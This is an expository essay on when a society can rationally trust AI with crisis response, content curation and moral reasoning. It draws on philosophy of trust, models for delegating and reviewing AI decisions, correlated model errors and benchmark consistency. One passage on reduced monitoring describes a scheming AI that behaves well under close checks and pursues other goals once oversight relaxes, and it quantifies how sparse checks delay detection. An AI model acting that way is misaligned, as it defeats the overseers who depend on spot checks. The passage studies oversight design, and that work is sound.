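# When a society can rationally trust AI with crisis response, information curation and moral reasoning

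## What trust is and what would be handed over

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much work that used to require human judgement. They look for tumours in medical scans, pick the next video for a viewer, and score telephone reports of child mistreatment to help officials decide whether to investigate. Governments and other public bodies must therefore decide how much judgement to hand over to them. This is hardest when the judgement affects a whole society, as it does in deciding what to do in an emergency, what people get to know, and what is right.

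Public discussion of the matter usually uses the word "trust". In 2019 a European Commission expert group published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", and companies including IBM and Microsoft have published their own frameworks. Most of these documents list properties of a trustworthy system, such as safety, fairness, transparency and explainability. Such a list does not explain why these properties would make a system worthy of trust, and philosophers disagree about whether software can be worthy of trust at all.

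### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, whatever its motives or obligations. People rely on alarm clocks, lifts and the corner shop in this way. Trust is reliance that exposes a person to another party's judgement, which that person partly stops checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* points out that the more closely people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person, however heavily they depend on them. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* extends the point to objects. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped thinking about whether it is sound.

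Trustworthiness is a property of the party that receives the trust. Either trust or trustworthiness can exist without the other, since people sometimes trust a fraud or fail to trust an honest stranger. Trust is warranted when evidence supports the belief that the trusted party is trustworthy for the task at hand, and a good outcome alone does not make it warranted.

Much of the modern debate about trust goes back to the moral philosopher Annette Baier. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will toward you and not only on their habits, fears or desire for profit. A person we trust can betray us, or at least let us down, whereas a person or thing we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed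 them but not let them down, because they were counting on his routine and not on any regard for them.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, illustrates the difference between reliability and trustworthiness with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it, so they may rightly call him reliable, but Ryan holds that they would be wrong to call him trustworthy. If they know his motive and he one day stops treating them well, they will have predicted wrongly, but he will not have betrayed their trust, because they never trusted him.

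On Katherine Hawley's account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it. Trustworthy people keep their commitments, "regardless of motive". Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, retell her example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may come to rely on the sandwiches, but he never took on a duty to bring them, so you have no grounds to feel betrayed if he comes without them one day. By this standard the fearful employer can be trustworthy despite his motive, because the law and the employment contract commit him to treating his staff decently and he does so.

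Hawley's version is easier to use for public institutions. Citizens rarely know a dam inspector's motives, but they can find out what the inspector has undertaken to do and whether the inspector did it. However, this version doesn't account for the fact that people sometimes trust others to see when a commitment no longer fits the situation, which matters in emergencies. Andrew Kirton, another philosopher, describes an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers kept to the duty, and he felt betrayed.

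### Whether an AI system can deserve trust

Ryan's employer is there to show on which side of the line AI falls. In Ryan's analysis, A trusts B to do something when A has confidence that B will do it, believes B competent, is vulnerable to B's failure, could feel betrayed by it, and expects B to act from good will or from a commitment to their relationship. An AI system can meet the conditions on confidence, competence and vulnerability, and no others. Good will requires that the other person matter to the system, and nothing matters to a system that feels nothing. A moral commitment requires someone who can take the blame for breaking it, and software cannot. What remains is prediction from past performance, which is all that the women have in the employer's case. (Some accounts of trust settle for self-interest, notably the political theorist Russell Hardin's.)

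The practical worry behind the conceptual one is that if people call the system trustworthy, its makers can blame it for failures, as a car manufacturer might dismiss a crash as the car's own decision. Ryan still allows for trust in the people and organisations that build and run AI. The argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because in 2020 Ryan regarded anything more general as speculative. Today's models are far more general, but that alone does not answer the objection, which is about caring and responsibility rather than skill.

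Even if machines cannot betray anyone, that may not rule out trusting them. Ryan cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light although Tavani's wife urgently needs a hospital. Tavani described feeling let down but thought it unfair to speak of betrayal, since the robot's programming left it no alternative. Baier places being let down between betrayal and mere disappointment, and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later philosophers for ignoring this middle category. If the possibility of being let down is enough to distinguish trust from reliance, the case against trusting machines is weaker. Ryan would answer that Tavani had misplaced his trust.

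Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, agree with Ryan that moral trust in AI is mistaken and add that it is unnecessary. In their sense, to trust is to expect the right thing for the right reasons, and AI systems cannot recognise reasons as right. Users need a good indication of how reliable the system is so that they can decide how much weight to give it, and the paper proposes showing them reliability scores. It limits the proposal to machine learning on data with a ground truth, meaning an independent fact that settles whether an output was correct, such as whether a tumour is present. The proposal therefore works best in diagnosis and worst in ethics, since there is no agreed ground truth for scoring moral judgements, and in an emergency the ground truth may arrive too late.

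Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that AI can be trustworthy without a human-like psychology. They define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and hold that artefacts have obligations because they have functions. A heart that doesn't pump blood is failing to do what it should, even though hearts have no motives. An artefact gets one function from its designer's intentions and can acquire another from its history. People still make knives because earlier knives cut well, so a knife ought to cut, whatever its designer intended. If the two functions conflict, the historical one takes precedence.

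Their test case is a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It runs exactly as designed, yet it is untrustworthy, because systems of that kind exist thanks to their record of finding tumours. The example also counts against extending Hawley's account to machines, because if a machine's commitments come from its design plan, this untrustworthy system has met all of them.

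YouTube's recommender, the software that chooses what to offer viewers next, is an awkward case for the function account too. The philosopher J. Adam Carter objected that it might perfectly fulfil its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that such a system is trustworthy at keeping people watching, much as a gang member can be a trustworthy gang member, but not at preventing conspiracy theorising, which is not among its functions. They say moral norms govern how people should use it and whether they should use it at all. This reply is consistent, but citizens want to know whether the recommender serves them, and they cannot learn that from the function account until someone has argued for what the recommender's function ought to be.

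Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, move the question from the system to the network around it. Their network has four parts: the technology, the companies that develop it, the professionals who use it, and the legal and social institutions that assign liability. Even if software can only be reliable, the people and institutions can be trustworthy in the full sense, and so can the network as a whole. Each relevant attribute *a<sub>j</sub>*, such as reliability or transparency, has a minimum *τ<sub>j</sub>* that depends on the context *C*. The value of a network *N* is then

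$$V(N,C)=\sum_j u_j(a_j)\quad\text{if every high-priority attribute satisfies } a_j\ge\tau_j(C),$$

and if any of them falls short, the network is untrustworthy. The function *u<sub>j</sub>* expresses how much a given level of that attribute is worth. The minimums are there to stop a great strength in one place from paying for a grave weakness in another.

Song and colleagues apply this to breast cancer detection. In one case, the system is about 95 percent accurate across demographic groups, but the network fails because the developers do not tell users about possible malfunctions, the physicians often lack the training to interpret the results, and no settled law assigns liability. In the other, the developers are open and conscientious and the liability regime is sound, but the system is less than 70 percent accurate. That network also fails, and it ranks lower than the first because reliability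 is the top priority. Song and colleagues admit that the exact minimums are somewhat arbitrary and suggest that experts, developers and regulators agree on them.

Kelp and Simion objected to an earlier version of the network view. They argued that every part of a network can operate with good will and perfect reliability while the network as a whole still treats some group unjustly, as in systemic racism. A minimum standard of fairness therefore helps only if someone measures how the whole network treats people, rather than each part separately.

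Much of what a society has to find out is the same whether it accepts Ryan's account of reliance or Simion and Kelp's account of trust. Both require evidence of competence, and under either someone must still weigh the likely harm and decide who will answer for it. The dispute matters where the reasons behind an output count as much as the output. This is so in moral reasoning and in taking a system's word as one would an expert's, which philosophers discuss as epistemic authority. The dispute also affects who has wronged the victim of a failure, which for Ryan is always a person or an organisation. The network account suits public decisions best because it includes those people and organisations without requiring anyone to settle what obligations a machine can have. "Trust in an AI system" can then sensibly mean trust in the system together with the people and institutions behind it.

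### The three tasks and the scale of delegation

Crisis response means deciding what to do when delay does harm. A system might choose which districts to evacuate first as a river rises. Information curation means selecting, ranking or summarising what people see, as YouTube's recommender does. Moral reasoning means judging what ought to happen when values conflict. A hospital might ask a model whether to keep treating an unconscious patient whose relatives disagree.

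Delegation means giving a system a small or large share in such a decision. In the flood, a system that only informs would forecast water levels and leave the rest to officials. A system that recommends would also name the districts to clear. A system with more authority would send the evacuation order in ten minutes unless an official vetoed it, and one with full authority would send the order on its own. Once a system can act unless vetoed, an order can go out because an official wasn't paying attention, whereas a recommendation would wait until the official approved it.

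A single tool can fall at more than one point on the scale. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Dorsch and Deroy discuss, combines hundreds of data items into a score for each call that alleges child mistreatment. Below a set threshold, the score informs a human screener, who may know things the score doesn't reflect, such as that parents in custody battles sometimes report each other repeatedly. Above the threshold, the score in effect makes the decision, because an investigation is mandatory.

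The nominal level of delegation can also mislead. A product may be called a recommender, but it acts alone if no editor approves each viewer's list of videos. A moral adviser officially only informs, but a tired committee that adopts its answer instead of forming its own has deferred to it and let it decide the case. Discretion also always has limits. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even with good intentions, the babysitter is untrustworthy because painting the nursery exceeds the discretion that comes with the job.

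### When a society does the trusting

A patient who doubts a diagnostic system may be able to ask for another opinion, but a family named in a child-welfare call had no say in the agency's choice of software. Ryan notes that people who never chose to delegate anything to AI are still vulnerable to it. Consent excuses much less when a public body takes a risk for everybody than when one person takes a risk.

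Scale also changes the risk. One physician's bad habit harms that physician's patients, but a fault in a system used by hundreds of hospitals can affect all of them at once. A hospital that checks its results against a neighbour's may miss such a correlated failure because both have made the same mistake.

A person can also trust on private grounds that a society lacks, such as long acquaintance. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) treat an AI system as part of a larger institution and call it trustworthy when it is competent at its task, responds to the morally relevant facts of the setting, and publicly provides evidence of both. Their account concerns decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a burden, but the demand for public evidence applies more widely, since people who must live under a decision cannot weigh evidence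 that officials keep to themselves.

People often rely on convenience or test scores instead of such evidence. They use a system because it is quick, cheap and easy to access, none of which bears on whether it deserves their trust. Test scores measure how a system did on particular questions under particular conditions, but people easily assume they also show how well it does work that the test never included.

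## When handing over a decision is worth the risk

A test score gives a public body at most one of the numbers it needs before it delegates a decision. The body also has to know how many of the system's mistakes somebody would catch, how much harm the others would do, and how well people would have done the same job. A simple model combines these numbers. Delegating is worth the risk when

$$e_A\,u_A\,h_A + c \;<\; e_P\,u_P\,h_P + d.$$

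The subscript *A* stands for AI and *P* for people. For each, *e* is the error rate, *u* is the share of errors that nobody catches in time, and *h* is the harm done by each uncaught error. The cost of checking the system is *c*, and the cost of the extra time people take to decide is *d*.

Suppose a river authority sets its sluice gates many times each season and could hand those decisions from its engineers to an AI system. The system errs in 4 percent of decisions and the engineers in 6 percent. An uncaught error does €100,000 of damage whoever makes it. Colleagues catch 70 percent of the engineers' errors but only half of the system's, because those look less familiar to them. Checking the system costs €500 per decision, and waiting for the engineers costs €400. The expected cost per decision is then 0.04 × 0.5 × €100,000 + €500 = €2,500 with the system, and 0.06 × 0.3 × €100,000 + €400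 = €2,200 with the engineers. The authority should keep its engineers, even though the system is more accurate.

An emergency can raise both the cost of delay and the share of errors that staff miss. Suppose that during a flood delay costs €2,000 instead of €400, and hurried staff miss 80 percent of the system's errors and 40 percent of the engineers'. A decision then costs €3,700 with the system and €4,400 with the engineers, so the authority should delegate. If delay cost only €1,000, the engineers would still be the better choice, at €3,400. An emergency alone is therefore not enough reason to delegate. The example keeps the error rates fixed, although the system and the engineers would probably both err more often in a flood unlike any they had learned from.

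The error rate, the share of errors that go uncaught and the harm per error all depend on the setting as much as on the software. The error rate has to be measured on the task at hand, and showing that it is very low takes a great many trials. The uncaught share depends on how long an output waits before it takes effect. Officials can review a draft evacuation order before issuing it, but a floodgate holds back water as soon as it closes. Even if a system and an engineer err equally often, the harm per error can differ, because the system may make mistakes that no engineer would.

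### How much to check

The inequality compares delegating every decision with delegating none. If a system can estimate its own chance of being right, it can act on some cases and pass the rest to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best cut-off, which is to hand a case back whenever that chance is below

$$1-\frac{\text{cost of asking a person}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

If an error is ten times as harmful as asking, the system should ask whenever it is less than 90 percent sure. If an emergency makes asking four times as harmful, the cut-off falls to 60 percent. The rule works only if the system is well calibrated, since an overconfident one will act when it should have asked.

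Errors also spread. A wrong water level leads to a wrong evacuation plan, which sends the buses to the wrong district. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) represents this with a formula for the cost per action when a share *a* of actions goes without review:

$$T(a)=c_r(1-a)+h\,a(1+\beta a).$$

Here *c<sub>r</sub>* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* measures how strongly unreviewed errors feed into later actions. If errors don't spread (*β* = 0), the best policy is to review everything when *h* exceeds *c<sub>r</sub>* and nothing when *h* is smaller. If they do spread, each further unreviewed action adds more expected harm than the last, so some review can be worthwhile even when the harm per action is small. In one example the harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy still reviews about a fifth of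 the actions. The model is conceptual and not estimated from data, but it gives a reason to keep spot checks on systems that seem too harmless to need them.

Checking an AI's work also takes effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, pass it to an AI, or pass it on and check the result. In the paper's illustration, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. If the worker redoes every task in which a check reveals an error, the worker must catch about 38 percent of the AI's errors before delegating succeeds as often as working alone. But workers weigh their own effort against their own losses, which are usually smaller than the institution's, so a rational worker may check less than the institution needs. A tiny difference in checking ability can also tip a worker from careful checking to none.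 A public body therefore has to measure how many errors its staff catch instead of assuming they catch as many as its rules require.

### What it costs to keep people in charge

The case for delegating to AI is strongest where human error and delay already kill people. Officials who confer for an hour while a river rises may issue a correct warning too late. People who demand proof that an AI system is safe before using it may be holding it to a standard they don't meet themselves, and people who might have lived die in the meantime.

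Some of the clearest numbers come from driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis. The taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, they would have had about 139 more crashes over the same distance.

Waymo itself claims a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), and 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). These claims deserve some discount because they come from the company. Hughes (2026) is sceptical even of the independent study, pointing out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that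 crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Still, even if the true reduction were only half of 68 percent, a city that kept such cars off its roads would be accepting crashes it could have prevented.

However, driving is a favourable case because cars repeat similar trips millions of times, crashes are easy to notice, and most crashes hurt few people. A regional evacuation has none of these features, so the driving figures show that refusing to delegate can cause harm, but they do not measure how much harm it causes in a flood.

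### Ten regions and one shared system

Suppose ten regions face the same crisis. If each relies on its own human team, and each team independently has a 5 percent chance of failing, the expected number of failures is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.05<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten instead rely on one AI system that has a 2 percent chance of failing everywhere at once, the expected number of failures drops to 0.2, but the chance that all ten fail rises to 2 percent.

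The shared system leads to 0.3 fewer regional failures on average, but it brings a 2 percent chance that all ten regions fail at once. Ten simultaneous failures can do more harm than ten separate ones, because a region in trouble normally borrows ambulances, shelters and staff from its neighbours. The shared system is therefore the worse choice if this extra harm is greater than the harm of 0.3 ÷ 0.02 = 15 regional failures, on top of the ten failures themselves.

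The example favors the human teams by assuming that they fail independently, though they may all use the same forecast and manual. If all ten teams failed together in 1 percent of crises, the break-even point would double to 30, because the shared system would add only one percentage point to the risk of total failure.

Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one algorithm "monoculture". *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each of them has. In a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared hiring algorithm need not leave more people jobless, because the number of jobs stays the same and a candidate whom one firm passes over can go to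 the next. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. In their simulations, a single system that pooled the information of many separate ones made better choices overall than the separate ones did.

The argument from hiring doesn't apply to floods. When one firm wrongly rejects a candidate, another can still hire them, but a region that wrongly decides not to evacuate gains nothing from its neighbours' decisions. Hedden and Raghavan leave fields such as medicine to future work. Their point about pooling does apply to floods, provided that the pooled systems have different information or make different mistakes.

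### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

One remedy is to give five regions one AI system and five another, but research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the two systems would not fail independently. If they did fail independently, they would fail together 0.04 percent of the time, and the break-even point would rise from 15 regional failures to 750.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Models also make similar errors in forecasting, which is closer to crisis work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports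 an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. With *k* judges and an average error correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

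$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2.$$

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. Simulated panels based on human answers were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so people share errors too, but fewer. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other.

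Buying from different developers is also a weak safeguard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are their error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 models, partly by reading the models' internal states. In one set of such readings, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another method of reading, they rose slightly. Individual error rates mattered more than family.

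The formula also applies to the ten regions. If two systems each fail 2 percent of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found between models' answers, both fail together 0.53 percent of the time, about thirteen times the rate for independent systems. The break-even point therefore falls from 750 regional failures to about 57. Adding a second system is still a large improvement, but much smaller than it would be if the failures were independent.

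With more than two systems, the correlations between pairs can understate how often they all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested missed the same mathematics problem 5.2 percent of the time, more than twice the 2.3 percent that their pairwise correlations predicted. No vote among those models could therefore have been right more than 94.8 percent of the time. The 5.2 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 17 problems, but anyone who wants to know how often every system fails together should count those cases directly.

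How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline used for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some questions are hard for every model, so models can get them wrong together without having copied each other. Kohli allowed for difficulty and found that it explained at most about a third of the panels' shortfall. The cause of a joint failure matters for choosing a remedy, though it makes no difference to the people in the ten regions. A different AI system may help if the cause is shared training, but if the crisis is simply hard, the human teams may fail too.

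### Harm that nobody can undo

Catching a mistake afterwards doesn't help if the action can't be undone. Suppose a dam operator can open a spillway now, which will destroy 100 houses, or wait an hour for a reading that will show whether opening it is necessary. There is a 30 percent chance that it isn't, and 10 houses downstream will be lost during the wait. Opening now means an expected needless loss of 30 houses, so the operator should wait. If the residents could repair the spillway's damage for the price of 20 houses, the expected needless loss would be equivalent to 6 houses, and the operator should open the spillway at once.

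People therefore have reason to be cautious about any choice they cannot undo, and sometimes that choice is to do nothing. Officials can call off an unnecessary evacuation at some expense, but they cannot rescue people who have already drowned. A sensible authority might let an AI system order evacuations but have people control the spillway, even if the system is equally accurate at both.

### When it is rational to monitor less

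Checking every decision forever would cancel much of what delegation saves. Several researchers therefore treat trust as reduced monitoring and ask when it is worthwhile. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies this with simulated players who meet repeatedly and can cooperate with or exploit each other. Finding out what a partner did uses resources. A trusting player checks every round until the partner has built up a good record, then checks only occasionally, at random, and returns to constant checking if a check reveals exploitation.

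This strategy did well across a wide range of checking costs. It also coped with honest errors, because a player who misses an occasional slip doesn't retaliate and start a feud. It is vulnerable to a partner who cooperates until checks become rare and then starts exploiting the player. A player who checks a quarter of the rounds takes four rounds on average to catch such a partner, and one who checks 4 percent takes 25. Perret and colleagues compare this partner to a scheming AI system, one that behaves well under close observation and pursues other goals once oversight relaxes.

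Monitoring less is rational when the savings outweigh the harm that could build up before the next check. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), an earlier modelling paper, found that trusting strategies did best when the stakes were intermediate and the interaction was repeated many times. Daily water-level forecasts may fit that description, but mass evacuations don't, because they are rare and a society cannot withstand four bad ones while it waits for a spot check.

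People's reasons for checking a system less also matter. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) compares physicians who use the same diagnostic system. One now checks it little, having used it many times and learned its error patterns. Another checks it little because colleagues praised it and the interface is pleasant. Only the first physician's trust is warranted. Patients trust the physician and the system as a pair, and they may be right to do so because the physician doesn't trust the system completely. Similarly, citizens can reasonably stop checking a public system if they have good evidence that somebody competent still checks it.

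### What the model can and cannot settle

Competence lowers the system's error rate, and calibration lowers the share of errors that go uncaught, because a calibrated system flags for review the cases it is likely to get wrong. Incentives affect both the harm per error and the honesty of the published error rate, because a developer who earns money from attention may record a success where the public would see harm. Governance mainly reduces the uncaught share by giving someone the time and authority to intervene, and it can also limit how many regions depend on one system. Epistemic integrity makes checking easier and more effective, since a checker can test a claim faster when its evidence and limits are visible.

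The expected harm from errors is the error rate times the share of errors that go uncaught times the harm each of those does, so strength in one factor can partly make up for weakness in another. Good checking can make a mediocre system safe enough to use. When there is no time to check, almost all errors go uncaught, and safety depends almost entirely on the system's competence and on limits to the damage a single error can do.

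All of this assumes that the harms can be expressed in one unit. Euros work for damaged fields, but deciding on an evacuation means weighing deaths against lost homes and weeks in a shelter, and filtering content means weighing false beliefs against silenced speakers. People disagree about how much each of these harms should count, so whoever fills in the harm term is making a moral judgement, even if it looks like a measurement. Adding up harms also hides who bears them, so a system could reduce total deaths by always flooding the same poor district. The minimum standards that Song and colleagues propose for their networks partly address this, because a society can rule out certain outcomes before adding up the harms. In moral reasoning, even the error rate is disputed, because people who disagree about what is right will also disagree about which answers were errors.

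## What test scores and track records can and cannot show

To learn a system's error rate, officials can look at tests before it goes into service and at its track record afterwards. Engineers judge bridges, drugs and aircraft largely on this sort of evidence. Some philosophers argue that such evidence can also justify believing an AI system whose workings nobody understands.

### Relying on a process nobody can follow

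A large AI model turns a question into an answer through billions of calculations that no person can follow. One response is to demand transparency, where developers reveal enough of the model's inner workings for users to understand how it produced an output. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes the main rival to that demand, computational reliabilism, which accepts that the system is opaque and instead requires evidence that it reliably produces correct outputs.

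The idea comes from a wider theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. On that theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. People were justified in believing their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. Doctors had good reason to give aspirin for pain for some seventy years before pharmacologists discovered in 1971 how it works. A physician who uses a tumour detector with a long and well-checked record is in much the same position.

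Reliabilists want more than test scores. Durán and Pozzi list three groups of indicators: the system's technical robustness, its fit with accepted computer-based scientific practice, and the social process by which scientists come to accept a result. A flood-forecasting system would do well on these if a small error in one gauge reading did not reverse its forecast, if its designers used methods that hydrologists already accept, and if hydrologists outside the company that built it had tried to find fault with it and failed.

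The case against making explanations a condition of trusting AI is strong. A convincing explanation can accompany a wrong answer, so requiring explanations does not guarantee safety. It would also disqualify many human experts. An experienced nurse, for example, often notices that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why.

It is hard to specify which process is reliable. The same software may forecast a broad lowland river well and a steep mountain stream badly, so its reliability depends on whether the process is described as "forecasting rivers" or "forecasting lowland rivers". Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is also a practical problem for public bodies, because the error rate they rely on will change with the description.

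### Trust in a stated contract

One remedy is to settle the description in advance. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) holds that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which it calls a contract. Any stated standard can be a contract, whether or not it is legally binding. A diagnostic system might meet a contract for overall accuracy but break one for equal accuracy between men and women, so nobody can say whether it is trustworthy without naming the contract.

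They also propose that trust is warranted only if it depends on how trustworthy the system really is. If a hospital would use a tumour detector just as confidently after its accuracy halved, the hospital's trust is unwarranted, however good the detector is today.

A river authority's contract might require a forecaster to predict the water level at six named gauges, twelve hours ahead, to within 20 centimetres, in floods no larger than the largest on record. Tests on past floods can provide evidence that the forecaster will meet this requirement. They provide much less evidence that it can tell the authority whom to evacuate, because that also depends on the roads, the hospitals and the residents who cannot leave without help.

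The contract also has to hold after the system is updated. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) argues that retraining is part of the nature of AI systems. To count as the same system, a retrained one must perform the same technical function, meet the same criteria of trustworthiness and keep a compatible level of trustworthiness. On this view a track record can carry over to a new version, but only testing will show whether it does. If the developer replaces the model without telling the authority, the authority may be relying on the record of a system it no longer has.

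### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system has been through *N* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in *n*, the authority needs a record so long that a system failing 1 time in *n* would produce it at most 5 percent of the time:

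$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)^N\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1/n)}\approx 3n.$$

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *n* is large, ln(1 − 1/*n*) is about −1/*n*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crises, an authority would need about 3,000 comparable crises without a failure. At two serious floods a year, that would take 1,500 years. A single failure would raise the number of crises needed to about 4,700. A system that has handled 30 crises without a failure may still fail in almost one crisis in ten.

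Simulation can supply more trials, but they may not be independent. If engineers generate 3,000 simulated floods by varying 20 real ones, a weakness that none of the 20 exposed may stay hidden in all 3,000. In the worst case, the simulations provide no more evidence than 20 trials would, and 20 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent.

Human crisis teams have not handled 3,000 crises without error either, and often the authority only needs to know whether the system does better than its staff. The engineers err in 6 percent of their sluice-gate decisions, so a run of 49 decisions without an error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the system errs less often than they do. However, a system with a true error rate of 4 percent would complete such a run only about one time in seven. To have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating that system's advantage,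 the authority would need to count errors over nearly 800 decisions. Weather forecasters do this routinely because they can check their predictions daily. The authority could collect that many sluice-gate decisions within a few years, but it could not do so for regional evacuations.

### Averages and unfamiliar conditions

Even a long record can mislead if it consists mostly of easy cases. Suppose two forecasters are each tested on 1,000 days, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 bring floods. The first is right on 945 ordinary days and 35 flood days, and the second on 933 ordinary days and 47 flood days. Both score 98 percent, but the first misses 15 floods and the second misses 3. An authority that sees only the overall scores cannot tell them apart, and if it chooses by price, it may well buy the one that misses more floods.

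Crises also differ from tests in ways that no breakdown of old results will reveal. A flood may sweep away the gauges the system depends on, or rise higher than any flood it learned from. The system's advice can also change the situation. If it sends every driver to the one road still open, that road will soon be jammed. Historical data don't show this effect because nobody was following the system's advice when they were collected.

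### One right answer and sixteen

Most published scores record how often a model is right when asked once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether 18 models are right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times.

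The stricter score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which means 16 right answers and no wrong ones. If the model got question *j* right *c<sub>j</sub>* times out of six, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}.$$

If a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family, its score on that family drops from 1 to 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers leave out the mistake.

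The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right, but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter consistency score. Small differences between models also grew on that score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and half from questions that it always got wrong. A user can catch many of the occasional errors by asking again and comparing the answers. This doesn't work for errors that a model makes every time, and asking a different model may not help much either. In one family of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

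Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. That is a bad sign for crisis work such as counting stranded cars in aerial photographs. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tested models on satellite records of land change, found a similar pattern. Over three attempts, six leading models gave both right and wrong conclusions on 13.7 percent of mapping questions, compared with 4.6 percent of questions that they could compute from recorded variables.

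Humanity's First Exam probably overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. It also isn't evidence that people are more consistent, because the people who tried the original questions answered each one only once, not sixteen times. They were right 90.8 percent of the time, even though Kelly and colleagues had already dropped any question that fewer than three out of four people solved.

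### Equal scores, unequal work

The research group Epoch AI has tried to make tests more like real work by giving models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded six models by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

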